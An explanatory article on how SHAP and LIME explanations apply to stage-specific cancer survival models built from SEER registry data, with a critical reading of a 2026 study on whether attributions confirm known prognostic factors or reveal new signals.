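# Explainable machine learning in cancer prognosis: does it confirm known factors or reveal new stage-dependent signals?

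## What are prognostic factors, registry codes and explanation methods?

Explainable machine learning in cancer prognosis means training a model to predict how a patient's cancer will turn out, then computing which facts about the patient influenced the prediction. The models learn from the records of past patients, which include their age, the size and type of the tumour, how far it had spread, what treatment they had, and whether they were alive some years later. Many of these models predict well, but a typical one combines hundreds of small decision trees, so nobody can tell by looking at it why one patient got a worse forecast than another. Explanation methods try to show why by giving each input a number for its contribution to the prediction.

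Some researchers think such a list mainly shows whether a model has picked up what doctors already know, while others think it can also point to things doctors have missed. *Stage-specific cancer survival prediction enriched by explainable machine learning* (Poorhasani and Iancu, 2026) concludes that explanation is mostly valuable as confirmation but can also uncover subtle patterns worth investigating, such as a code meaning that nobody examined the patient's lymph nodes. Assessing either claim requires some knowledge of what goes into these models and how the explanations are produced.

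### Prognosis and stage

A prognosis is an estimate of how a disease will go. Doctors usually express it as survival over a fixed period, most often five years. Overall survival counts deaths from any cause, while cancer-specific survival counts only deaths from the cancer.

A prognostic factor is anything that helps with the estimate. The National Cancer Institute's *prognostic factor* entry, in the US cancer research agency's dictionary, covers any situation, condition or patient characteristic that helps to estimate the chance of recovery or of the disease coming back. The definition does not require the factor to cause anything. For solid tumours (those that form a mass, unlike leukaemias) the well-established factors include:

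- age, along with general health before the cancer
- spread, meaning how far the tumour has grown or travelled
- lymph nodes, the small filters that drain nearby tissue and are often an early place for a cancer to spread to
- grade, meaning how abnormal the cells look under a microscope
- surgery, meaning whether the patient had an operation on the tumour and which one

Most of these also appear in the National Cancer Institute's *Understanding Cancer Prognosis*, a guide for patients, which lists response to treatment rather than surgery. Surgery differs from the other factors because it describes care rather than the tumour. Patients who have an operation tend to live longer, partly because operations work and partly because surgeons operate on people who are fit enough and whose tumours can be removed. Surgery is therefore a good predictor of survival, but only part of that association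 is an effect of the surgery itself.

Stage summarises spread at diagnosis. Clinicians often use stages I to IV, but American registries also use a coarser scale, Summary Stage. The CDC's *Stage at Diagnosis*, from the US public health agency, gives its three main categories:

- Localized cancer has not left the organ where it began.
- Regional cancer has grown directly beyond that organ or has reached nearby lymph nodes.
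- Distant cancer has reached other organs or remote lymph nodes.

The current coding manual, *Summary Stage 2018* (Ruhl, Callaghan and Schussler, 2025), splits the regional category into direct extension only (code 2), lymph nodes only (code 3) and both (code 4). A patient can therefore have regional disease without cancer in any lymph node. The manual applies to diagnoses from 2018 onwards. Diagnoses from 2001 to 2017 come under an earlier edition, according to the National Cancer Institute's *SEER Summary Stage*, but the broad categories are the same.

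Registrars assign stage using the whole medical record, including scans and physical examinations as well as the pathologist's report. Under the current manual, a pathologist's finding about a node overrides a scan of the same node, but a scan can be enough when there is no pathology. A patient's cancer can therefore be classified as regional based on a scan, even if no node was examined under a microscope.

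### Codes that look like counts

Most large prognosis models are trained on data from cancer registries, which are databases of people with cancer in a given area. The best known in the United States is the National Cancer Institute's SEER (Surveillance, Epidemiology, and End Results) program, which covers about 48 percent of the population. The CDC's *Cancer Registries* describes how hospitals, doctors' offices and laboratories send in their cases, and how trained registrars turn each medical record into standardized codes. Models receive these codes rather than the records themselves, and some codes are easy to misread without the manual.

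Two fields about lymph nodes matter most here. "Regional nodes positive" records how many nearby nodes contained cancer, and "regional nodes examined" records how many the pathologist looked at. Both are two-digit fields that mix counts with codes that have other meanings. The table uses the archived SEER codes in the National Cancer Institute's *Coding CS Reg LNs Positive* for the first field, and the current standard from NAACCR, the association that maintains data standards for North American registries, for the second.

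| Code | Regional nodes positive | Regional nodes examined |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | All examined nodes negative | No nodes examined |
| 01–89 | Exact number of positive nodes | Exact number of nodes examined |
| 90 | 90 or more positive | 90 or more examined |
| 95 | Positive needle aspiration of a node | Needle aspiration only, no nodes removed |
| 96 | Not a valid code | Nodes removed as a sampling, number unknown |
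| 97 | Positive nodes documented, number unspecified | Nodes removed as a dissection, number unknown |
| 98 | No nodes examined | Nodes removed, number and type of procedure unknown |
| 99 | Unknown or not applicable | Unknown whether anyone examined nodes |

The code 00 means that a pathologist examined nodes and found no cancer when it appears in the positive field, but that no pathologist examined any nodes when it appears in the examined field. If no nodes were examined, the registrar enters 98 in the positive field and 00 in the examined field, following the National Cancer Institute's *General Rules* for each field. The dataset therefore records the same fact under two different numbers. The rule also covers operations in which the surgeon removed tissue that should contain nodes but the pathologist found none in it, so a 98 does not prove that the patient had no surgery.

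Treating the positive field as an ordinary count will distort the results. If nine patients have unexamined nodes, coded 98, and a tenth has two positive nodes, the column's average is (9 × 98 + 2) / 10 = 88.4, which is not a meaningful node count. A logistic regression that gives the column a single weight will treat a 98 as ninety-eight cancerous nodes. A model built from decision trees can instead split the column at a value such as 90 to separate the special codes from the real counts. It can then learn that patients coded 98 have poor outcomes, even if the analyst hasn't specified what the code means.

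Tumour type has a related problem. Registries record the histologic subtype, the type of tumour as seen under the microscope, with a code from the *International Classification of Diseases for Oncology*. In the third edition, as the WHO's *International Classification of Diseases for Oncology, 3rd Edition (ICD-O-3)* sets out, four digits give the type and a fifth, after a slash, gives the behaviour, such as benign or malignant. *Basic Differences*, an archived registry training page, has the example of adenocarcinoma, a cancer of gland-forming cells, which gets 8140/3. Signet ring cell adenocarcinoma gets 8490/3. (A newer edition, according to IARC's *ICD-O-4*, from the WHO's cancer research agency, lengthens the type code to five characters.)

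These numbers are only names, so the difference of 350 between codes 8140 and 8490 has no meaning. The usual remedy is one-hot encoding, which replaces the single column with one column per code. Each patient has a 1 in the column for their own tumour type and a 0 in all the others. This removes the false ordering, but it also gives every rare subtype a column made almost entirely of zeros, and the explanation method will assign each of these columns its own number.

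### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Before explaining a model, researchers check how well it predicts. A common measure is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a survival classifier, this is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen non-survivor. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

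*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines attribution, which is done after a model makes a prediction, as the narrow problem of splitting that single prediction into one contribution per input. The most popular solution uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted it to machine learning under the name SHAP, treating the inputs as the players and the prediction as their winnings.

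An input's contribution is hard to measure because it depends on which other inputs the model already has. Suppose a model predicts a 0.20 risk of death for a patient when it has no information about them. Given only input A (say, that the patient is 80), it predicts 0.30. Given only B (that the tumour is large), it predicts 0.40, and given both, 0.60. A therefore adds 0.10 if it comes first, from 0.20 to 0.30, and 0.20 if it comes after B, from 0.40 to 0.60. There is no reason to prefer either order, so the Shapley value averages them, which gives 0.15 for A. Similarly, B adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.25.

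The general formula does this for any number of inputs:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

Here F is the full set of inputs, S is any subset that leaves out input i, and f(S) is the prediction when the model is given only the inputs in S. The bracketed term is the change in the prediction when i is added to S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two inputs, each fraction is one half, so the value for A is ½ × 0.10 + ½ × 0.20 = 0.15.

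The contributions and the base value always add up to the model's prediction. Here, the base value of 0.20, which is the prediction with no inputs known, plus 0.15 and 0.25 gives 0.60. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that only Shapley values satisfy both this property and two other reasonable requirements: a missing input gets no credit, and an input's credit never falls when its contribution grows or stays the same.

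Because Shapley values add up to the total effect, they can hide interactions between factors. Alone, A raises the risk by 0.10 and B by 0.20, but together they raise it by 0.40. The extra 0.10 comes from the combination, and the Shapley method splits it equally between A and B. Someone who sees only A's value of 0.15 cannot tell that part of A's effect depends on B.

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP represents an unknown input by averaging predictions over the values it might have taken. There is more than one way to do this averaging. The number of input subsets also doubles with each added input, reaching 262,144 for 18 inputs, so software samples the subsets or uses shortcuts. TreeSHAP is an efficient algorithm for models made of decision trees, and it often reports contributions in log-odds rather than as probabilities.

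### Fitting a simple model near one patient

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) takes another route. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, reasoned that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply in the neighbourhood of one case, much as a short stretch of a curve looks straight. For a patient in a table of clinical data, the procedure runs roughly like this:

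1. Make many altered copies of the patient, changing some inputs each time.
2. Run every copy through the complex model and keep its predictions.
3. Weight the copies by how closely they resemble the real patient.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one with only a handful of inputs, to those weighted predictions.
5. Read the weights of the simple model as the explanation.

LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). The term L measures how badly g imitates the complex model f near the patient, π defines "near", and Ω penalises complexity in g. The user has to choose how quickly the weights fall off with distance and how many inputs g may keep, and different choices can give different explanations for the same patient. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's usual settings are rules of thumb, and that its contributions need not add up to the prediction as Shapley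 values do. The complex model may also curve sharply even close to the patient, and then no linear model will describe it faithfully. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the simple model fits and reporting that with the explanation.

### From one patient to a whole dataset

Both methods were developed as local explanations, which explain one prediction at a time. A global explanation describes how a model behaves overall. The usual way to get one from SHAP is to compute values for every patient, then average their absolute values for each input to rank the inputs by global importance. An input that hardly matters across the dataset may still determine the forecast for a particular patient, and Ribeiro and colleagues warn that the reverse also happens.

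Averaging can make a rare tumour type look unimportant even when it strongly affects the predictions for patients who have it. Suppose 20 of 5,000 patients have an unusual subtype that moves their predicted risk by 0.30, while the subtype variable contributes almost nothing for everyone else. Its mean absolute SHAP value is about 0.0012. A variable that moves every patient's predicted risk by only 0.02 has a mean value more than sixteen times as high.

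Papers often display all the individual SHAP values in a beeswarm plot. Each row is an input and each dot in the row is a patient. A dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, so dots far from the centre line are patients whose prediction that input changed a lot. Dots pile up where many patients have similar SHAP values. Colour shows the value of the input, normally red for high and blue for low. If the red dots in the age row are on the higher-risk side, the model predicts worse outcomes for older patients. The documentation for SHAP's *beeswarm plot* notes that the default order of the rows, by mean absolute value, favours broad average effects over rare large ones. Sorting by the largest single value instead would rank the unusual subtype in the earlier example higher than the input that slightly changes every patient's prediction.

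Reading such a plot correctly requires knowing which outcome lies to the right, since some models predict death and others survival. It also requires knowing what a "high" value means in a registry field. If an analyst has not recoded the positive-nodes column, the reddest dots are the codes 98 and 99, which mark patients whose nodes nobody examined or whose record is unclear about them. A reader would naturally mistake these for patients with many cancerous nodes.

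### Checking a model and learning about a disease

People use explanation methods for two different purposes, which Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) call model audit and scientific inference. Their paper, *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, criticizes research on these methods for often conflating the two. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists more uses but also distinguishes assessing a model's capabilities from learning about the domain.

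An audit checks what the model is doing, so the explanation has to match the model even when the model is bad. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it got 94 percent of the held-out posts right. LIME successfully explained this bad model by showing that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes a direct test for models that analyze tissue images, which is to cover the region the explanation highlights. If the explanation does not change, the model was using something else.

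A faithful explanation of a model is only a start when the goal is to learn about patients and their disease. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that accurate predictions and a faithful explanation do not by themselves justify a claim about how the phenomenon works. The purpose of an explanation can also affect which calculation to run. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compared two versions of the Shapley value and found that one suited credit scoring and the other biological discovery.

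For example, if a model for regional bowel cancer gives code 98 (no lymph nodes examined) a large attribution towards death, an auditor has nearly everything they need. They know that the model relies on the code, and someone can now decide whether it should. A cancer researcher still has to find out why the nodes weren't examined. The patients may have been too frail for an operation, or the surgeon may have judged the tumour impossible to remove, and the attribution would look the same in both cases.

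## What did the study that makes both claims find?

Poorhasani and Iancu, whose January 2026 paper makes both claims, trained models to predict five-year survival in people with colorectal (bowel), stomach or liver cancer. They used SEER records from 2004 to 2015 and built separate models for each stage of each cancer, nine groups of patients in all. They examined which inputs influenced the predictions in each group.

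| Cancer | Patients | Localized | Regional | Distant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal | 53,100 | 17,582 (33.1%) | 18,884 (35.6%) | 16,634 (31.3%) |
| Stomach | 11,350 | 3,155 (27.8%) | 3,292 (29.0%) | 4,903 (43.2%) |
| Liver | 13,700 | 6,791 (49.6%) | 4,520 (33.0%) | 2,389 (17.4%) |

### Why they modelled each stage separately

Most earlier survival models were trained on patients at all stages together. Kate and Nadig (2017) trained a separate breast cancer model for each stage, and believed they were the first to do so, according to *Persistence of data-driven knowledge to predict breast cancer survival*, a later retest of their work. They used four stages: in situ (the earliest, in which the abnormal cells have not invaded the surrounding tissue), localized, regional and distant. They compared these models with joint models trained on patients at all stages.

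*Stage-Specific Predictive Models for Cancer Survivability* (Sagheb Hossein Pour, 2016), a master's thesis advised by Kate, made the same comparison for five major cancers. For each stage, the model built for that stage predicted best, and the most important inputs differed between stages. The thesis also found that testing a model on all stages at once overestimates how well it works.

Poorhasani and Iancu's results show how large that overestimate could be. Their performance figures imply that roughly 83 percent of patients with localized colorectal cancer counted as survivors, compared with about 54 percent of those with regional disease and 7.5 percent of those with distant disease. A model that used only stage to predict survival would have an AUC of about 0.83 on all the colorectal patients together, because survivors mostly have earlier-stage disease than non-survivors. Within any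 single stage, its AUC would be 0.5, which is no better than chance.

Joint models also make it harder to use explanations to find stage-dependent signals. The explanations are likely to attribute much of the prediction to stage, or to any input that stands in for it, and they average the importance of a factor that matters only in distant disease over patients at every stage.

Pour and Kate (2018) continued the thesis work in a conference paper that used traditional methods such as logistic regression and decision trees. Poorhasani and Iancu adopted that paper's definition of five-year survival and added newer types of model. They based their search for good model settings on *Predicting cancer survival at different stages*, in which Kamble, Wang and colleagues (2025) built stage-specific models for bladder, breast and prostate cancer.

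Kamble and colleagues added fairness to the programme, which broadly means checking whether a model serves some groups of patients worse than others. The group's short account of the project, *Predicting Cancer Survival by Stage Using Explainable ML*, stresses that fairness and explainability both matter for identifying the factors that influence survival. It names none of these factors and gives no figure for any gap between groups, so it is more a statement of purpose than evidence for either claim.

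All of these studies used SEER data, and they share methods and some people. Ahmad Tafti co-authored the 2025 study and commented on the 2026 one. Agreement between these studies is therefore weaker support than agreement between unrelated teams with different data would be.

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of a new stage-specific nomogram model*, studied 101,277 colon cancer cases from SEER and 809 from a hospital in Xi'an, China. Their stage-specific models had a better five-year AUC than a single unified model in the SEER data, but not in the hospital patients.

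### How well the models predicted

Poorhasani and Iancu compared logistic regression with three more complex models. Random forest averages many decision trees, while AdaBoost and CatBoost build a series of models, each trained to reduce the errors of the earlier ones. The researchers tested all four with stratified K-fold cross-validation. This method splits the patients into K groups with similar shares of survivors, trains a model on all but one group, tests it on the remaining group, and repeats until every group has been used for testing. They also gave extra weight to the rarer outcome during training, so that a model could not do well by always predicting the more common one.

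CatBoost performed best overall. The table gives its results for colorectal cancer, with logistic regression for comparison. Precision is the share of predicted survivors who survived, and recall is the share of actual survivors whom the model identified.

| Colorectal stage | Logistic regression AUC | CatBoost AUC | CatBoost precision | CatBoost recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localized | 0.805 | 0.821 | 0.873 | 0.977 |
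| Regional | 0.758 | 0.809 | 0.682 | 0.912 |
| Distant | 0.821 | 0.860 | 0.422 | 0.486 |

CatBoost gains only 0.016 over logistic regression in localized disease, but 0.051 in regional disease. Logistic regression's weights can be read without tools like SHAP or LIME, so the case for using CatBoost, which needs such tools, is strongest in regional disease.

The distant row has the highest AUC but by far the worst precision and recall. AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, whereas precision and recall also depend on the cutoff for predicting survival and tend to be lower when survivors are scarce. The reported accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 7.5 percent of this group survived. Predicting death for every patient would therefore be about 92.5 percent accurate, slightly better than CatBoost's 91.2 percent. AdaBoost had the highest accuracy of the four models, 92.8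 percent, but found only 9 percent of the survivors. Poorhasani and Iancu were sensible to judge the models by AUC, but an AUC of 0.860 does not mean that the model can reliably identify the people who will survive distant bowel cancer.

The AUCs for stomach cancer were higher still. CatBoost reached 0.956 in localized disease, barely ahead of AdaBoost (0.952) and random forest (0.951). In distant stomach cancer, CatBoost correctly identified 78 percent of the survivors, and about 56 percent of the patients it predicted would survive did.

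The results for distant liver cancer need the most caution. CatBoost had a precision of 0.857, a recall of 0.545 and an accuracy of 98.7 percent in this group, which together imply that about 55 of the 2,389 patients survived. Five-fold cross-validation would put about eleven survivors in each test set, and finding six of eleven gives a recall of 0.545. Finding one more or one fewer would change the recall by nine percentage points, and the results table gives no margins of error. What the explanations show about this group depends on how the model separated those roughly 55 survivors from the other patients.

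### The inputs that ranked highest

The explanations cover only CatBoost. For each of the nine groups, Poorhasani and Iancu ranked the inputs by SHAP and marked the top five on a chart. "Extension" in their lists is a registry code for how far the tumour has grown into or beyond the organ.

| Stage | Prominent across the cancers | Prominent in particular cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Localized | Surgery code, tumour size, extension, age | |
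| Regional | Age, extension | Nodes positive, nodes examined and radiation in colorectal and stomach |
| Distant | Age, surgery code | Node fields in colorectal; histology code 8936 in stomach; histology codes 9133 and 8970 in liver |

Everything here would be familiar to a cancer doctor except the three histology codes, which stand for rare tumour types and appear only in the distant row.

The chart shows whether an input made the top five, but not how much or in which direction it moved the predictions. An input that ranks fifth in one stage and sixth in the next will drop off the chart, even if its SHAP values hardly changed. Some differences between the rows also follow from how the stages are defined. Localized cancer has not reached the lymph nodes, so the number of positive nodes can't distinguish one localized patient from another, and we should expect it to become useful in regional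 disease.

### What the LIME chart rests on

Poorhasani and Iancu made a similar chart from LIME, which contains most of the detail behind their more surprising observations. Age appeared in nearly every group. Surgery code 0 (no operation) appeared at several stages of stomach and liver cancer. Code 98 (no nodes examined) appeared only in regional colorectal and regional stomach cancer. Rare histology codes appeared mostly in distant disease, and marital status appeared once, in localized liver cancer.

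LIME explains one prediction at a time, so the chart depends on which patients were chosen. According to the methods section, the researchers ran LIME on the patients with the lowest predicted survival, both within each stage of each cancer and across all stages combined. They don't describe averaging LIME results over many patients. The wording could mean several patients per group, but more likely means one. If so, each cell of the chart reflects a single person, and the whole chart describes nine people out of 78,150.

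Marital status appeared once, which means only that it affected the forecast for one patient with localized liver cancer. Poorhasani and Iancu infer from its rarity that marital status has no primary role in predicting survival, but nine patients are too few to support that conclusion or its opposite.

The pattern for code 98 has the same weakness. LIME can list "nodes positive = 98" as a reason only for a patient whose record contains a 98. The code may therefore appear in two groups because the two patients chosen from them had unexamined nodes. It may be absent from the other groups because the chosen patients had their nodes examined, or because five other inputs outweighed it.

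One of the paper's own examples conflicts with the chart's apparent pattern. Poorhasani and Iancu describe a 90-year-old with localized colorectal cancer, an extension code of about 300 and no examined nodes. LIME listed "nodes examined = 0" among the strongest reasons for predicting death, along with age and extension. Because no nodes were examined, this patient's nodes-positive field should hold a 98. The lack of examined nodes, which supposedly emerged as a signal only in regional disease, was therefore also pushing a localized patient's forecast towards death, but LIME attributed the effect to the nodes-examined column.

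The histology codes in the same patient's explanation are easy to misread. LIME listed codes 8020 and 8262, among others, as contributing slightly towards survival. A tumour has only one histology code, so at least one of those contributions must come from the patient *not* having the corresponding tumour type.

The researchers also chose patients by lowest predicted survival. The lowest among thousands is an extreme case, and the reasons for an extreme forecast may not be the ones that matter for most patients. This makes it hard to see why the paper calls the 90-year-old representative. Comparing the SHAP values for code 98 across all patients who have it, at every stage, would be more informative. It would show whether the model treats unexamined nodes differently in regional disease, but not why.

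### The two claims and the evidence each needs

Poorhasani and Iancu make the confirmation claim in their conclusion, where they say that the primary value of explainability lies in "confirming that machine learning models learn clinically sensible reasoning", not in discovering new predictors. They support this by pointing out that their models relied mainly on age, surgery, tumour size, extension and lymph nodes, and that earlier clinical studies had linked several of these to survival.

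The study then claims that some less obvious patterns show explanation methods can also uncover "subtle, stage-dependent signals that may warrant further clinical investigation". Its examples are code 98 and the scattered influence of rare histologic subtypes.

These claims are compatible, because explanations can be useful mostly for confirming known factors and still occasionally reveal something new. A model could rely on well-known factors for nearly all of its predictions and still have picked up one pattern that nobody had noticed. The claims would conflict only if Poorhasani and Iancu had said that explanations never reveal anything new, and their claim is much weaker than that.

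The two claims need different evidence. To establish that a particular model confirms known factors, researchers have to show that the explanation describes the model correctly, and that the inputs the model relies on, and the direction in which each shifts the prediction, match what doctors already know. They can do this with the model, its data and the existing literature. Poorhasani and Iancu have a good part of this evidence, and their SHAP rankings are stronger than their LIME chart because SHAP summarises whole groups of patients.

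Poorhasani and Iancu make a modest discovery claim, saying only that the patterns "may warrant" a closer look. Code 98 and the rare subtypes are candidate signals, meaning patterns that an explanation has highlighted but nobody has yet tested. Even a candidate should appear in more than one or two patients, and someone should check that it isn't already known or a product of how registrars code the data. To call it a new signal, researchers would also have to show that it improves predictions beyond the known factors and holds in patients from elsewhere. Calling it stage-dependent would require a direct comparison between stages as well. Poorhasani and Iancu ask for validation in independent and more diverse groups of patients.

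Similar findings have been retested before. *Persistence of data-driven knowledge to predict breast cancer survival* retested fifteen conclusions from Kate and Nadig's study on SEER breast cancer cases from 1988 to 2009, using the same inputs and kinds of model. The conclusions concerned survival rates, model performance and which clinical factors mattered most. Only eight of the fifteen (53 percent) were true of the longer period, and six of those eight (75 percent) stayed true over time.

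One of the conclusions that did not hold up was that tumour grade is important for predicting survival in distant breast cancer. Kate and Nadig had based their analysis of distant disease on 2,682 cases from 2004 to 2008. Poorhasani and Iancu's finding about rare subtypes in distant liver cancer is the same kind of conclusion, drawn from the same registry and slightly fewer patients.

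## Does an attribution describe the disease or only the model?

On its own, an attribution describes only the model. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) points out that SHAP values are calculated without using patients' outcomes. A model that predicts badly can therefore produce a SHAP chart that looks as convincing as a good model's.

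Anyone who wants to say something about cancer has to support further claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What it takes to support it |
|---|---|
| The model used the factor | An attribution that is faithful to the model |
| The factor is associated with survival | A comparison with real outcomes, in patients the model was not trained on |
| The factor adds to known factors | Better predictions with the factor than without it, when the known factors are already in the model |
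| The factor causes longer or shorter survival | A randomized trial, or assumptions about causes that the data alone cannot supply |

A very accurate model can use inputs that have nothing to do with the outcome. Ewald and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases in which two nearly identical inputs, x₁ and x₂, were unrelated to the outcome. Their linear model explained 99.7 percent of the variation in new cases, but it contained the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂. The two halves cancelled out, so the term did not harm the predictions. Permutation importance shuffles one column at a time and measures how much worse the predictions get. Shuffling either input broke the cancellation, so the method rated both as relevant.

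A factor can also be associated with survival but add nothing to the other factors. A noisy copy of tumour size would predict survival on its own, but it is useless to a doctor who has the real measurement. Conversely, a factor can be useful only in combination with another. If an outcome occurs only when exactly one of two coins lands heads, neither coin predicts it alone, but together they determine it. Ewald and colleagues conclude that no single importance score can show both whether a factor is associated with the outcome and whether it adds to other factors.

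### When two columns carry the same fact

Registry data contain many overlapping inputs, such as the two lymph node fields that both indicate whether any nodes were examined. How SHAP divides credit between such inputs depends on the model and the version of SHAP.

Suppose columns A and B are always equal, with an average of 0, and a patient has a 1 in both. The three models below make identical predictions for every real patient, and for this one they predict 0.4 above the average prediction.

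| Model | Interventional SHAP: A | Interventional SHAP: B | Conditional SHAP: A | Conditional SHAP: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4A | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.2A + 0.2B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1.4A − 1.0B | 1.4 | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The versions of SHAP differ in how they fill in an input whose value is treated as unknown. Interventional SHAP draws values for it from the whole dataset, regardless of the known inputs. Chen and colleagues show that, for a linear model, each input's attribution is then its weight times the difference between its value and its average, β(x − μ). The attributions therefore follow the model's weights exactly, even in the third model, where B appears to lower the prediction.

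Conditional SHAP (Chen and colleagues call it observational) draws the missing value only from patients who match on the known inputs. Knowing either A or B gives the other, so whichever column comes first gets the full 0.4 and the other gets nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each column 0.2, even in the first model, which doesn't use B. If A and B were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9 rather than 1, that model's conditional values would be 0.22 for A and 0.18 for B.

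Each version has a drawback. Interventional SHAP runs the model on impossible patients, for example one with twelve lymph nodes examined and a code for no nodes examined. The training data contain no such patients, so the model's predictions for them are more or less arbitrary. Conditional SHAP avoids this but requires estimating how the inputs depend on each other, which *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) lists as its disadvantage.

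A low SHAP rank is therefore weak evidence that a factor doesn't matter. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Multicollinearity* (2024) warns that when two overlapping inputs are both associated with the outcome, the original form of SHAP may give only one of them a high score, and which one can depend on chance in training. Treating the overlapping inputs as a single input can avoid this. In the example, A and B together get 0.4 from all three models under both versions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attribution to separate inputs can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and so also argues for attributing to groups.

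### True to the model or true to the data?

Chen and colleagues argue that neither version is right in general. Interventional SHAP is "true to the model" because it always assigns zero to an input the model ignores. Conditional SHAP credits inputs that carry information about the prediction, even if the model doesn't use them directly, which makes it "true to the data".

A linear model of five-year mortality in 25,535 people from a US health survey shows the difference between interventional and conditional SHAP. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index no credit. Conditional SHAP gave it some because it is correlated with inputs the model did use.

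Chen and colleagues ran two further experiments to test which version is more useful. In the first, they reset each applicant's highest-ranked inputs to the average in a model predicting loan defaults. The predicted risk fell much faster when they ranked the inputs with interventional SHAP, because conditional SHAP had given credit to inputs that had little effect on the model. In the second, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. This time, conditional SHAP found more of the 40 genes. The model was a lasso, a type of regression that tends to pick one input from a correlated group and drop the others, so interventional SHAP gave the dropped genes no credit.

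Attributions also depend on the type of model. Chen and colleagues replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which tends to keep correlated inputs and share the weight among them. The model itself then spread the credit across these inputs, so interventional SHAP could show it. A researcher looking for candidate signals may gain as much from changing the model as from changing the explanation method.

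*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) disputes part of this and calls conditional Shapley values true to both the model and the data. It proposes splitting each value into a direct effect, through the model's use of the input, and an indirect effect, through other inputs that depend on it. Reporting the two parts separately for cancer models would help readers see, for example, that body mass index had no direct effect on the mortality model and that its entire attribution came through other inputs.

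An attribution that is true to the data still reflects only the data's correlations. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) compares cases where one input causes another, where a third factor causes both, and where each influences the other. The ordinary conditional Shapley values are the same in every case, so a researcher cannot use them to determine which of two correlated factors is driving the other.

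### What an attribution leaves out about the model

It is easy to read too much into an attribution, even as a description of the model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a positive SHAP value for age doesn't imply that the model would predict a higher risk if the patient were slightly older, though people often read it that way.

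In a model with one input, the SHAP value is the prediction for this patient minus the average prediction. If a model predicts a 0.2 risk of death for patients under 60 and 0.4 for everyone else, and half the patients are under 60, the average is 0.3. A 70-year-old then gets an attribution of +0.1 for age, but the prediction would be the same at 65 or 75. Another model's predicted risk might rise with age and equal the average at 70. The same patient would then get an attribution of zero, although each extra year raises the predicted risk.

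The theorem generalises this. Suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide between two accounts of how the model behaves near a given patient, such as "risk rises with age" and "risk falls with age". The test's specificity can then be no higher than one minus its sensitivity, which is what guessing at random achieves. The result holds under these conditions:

- The attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, and in a model without interactions each input gets what it would get alone. SHAP satisfies both requirements.
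- The class of possible models is flexible enough to behave one way near the patient and quite differently elsewhere.
- The input can take more than a few values.
- The data used as the baseline include values outside the neighbourhood in question.

The theorem is a worst-case result, so it shows that an attribution offers no guarantee without further assumptions, not that every attribution misleads. It doesn't apply to linear models, whose weights are the same everywhere, or to a one-hot column for a tumour type, which is always 0 or 1. Strictly, it doesn't cover tree-based models such as CatBoost either, because the proof uses models made of sloping line segments and trees produce steps. But tree-based models can still have the same problem, as the model with a jump at 60 shows, because it is a step function too.

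Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attribution methods on ordinary neural networks, using five tabular and three image datasets. They checked whether the attributions showed which direction of change in an input would raise the prediction, and whether the prediction was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, probably because both questions concern the model's behaviour near one case, which LIME tries to approximate. None of the datasets concerned cancer survival, so the experiments don't measure how often SHAP misleads on registry models.

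They suggest changing the input, running the model again and checking how the prediction changes. For a model that has ten inputs and whose predictions can't change too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90 percent of cases where the model is sensitive to a small change, with no false alarms. That takes little computation for most survival models. Testing a registry code with only a few possible values takes a handful of runs per patient.

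### Different methods and models give different answers

Researchers who apply several explanation methods to one model often get different feature rankings. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84 percent of the data scientists interviewed had encountered such disagreement in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), which builds on that research, adds that practitioners then have little concrete evidence about which explanation to trust, if any.

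According to Ewald and colleagues' summary of the same research, participants mostly settled these disagreements on superficial grounds, such as how recent a method was or whether its output matched their intuition. If a cancer researcher tries several methods and publishes the one that ranks age and stage highest, its agreement with known clinical factors results partly from that choice.

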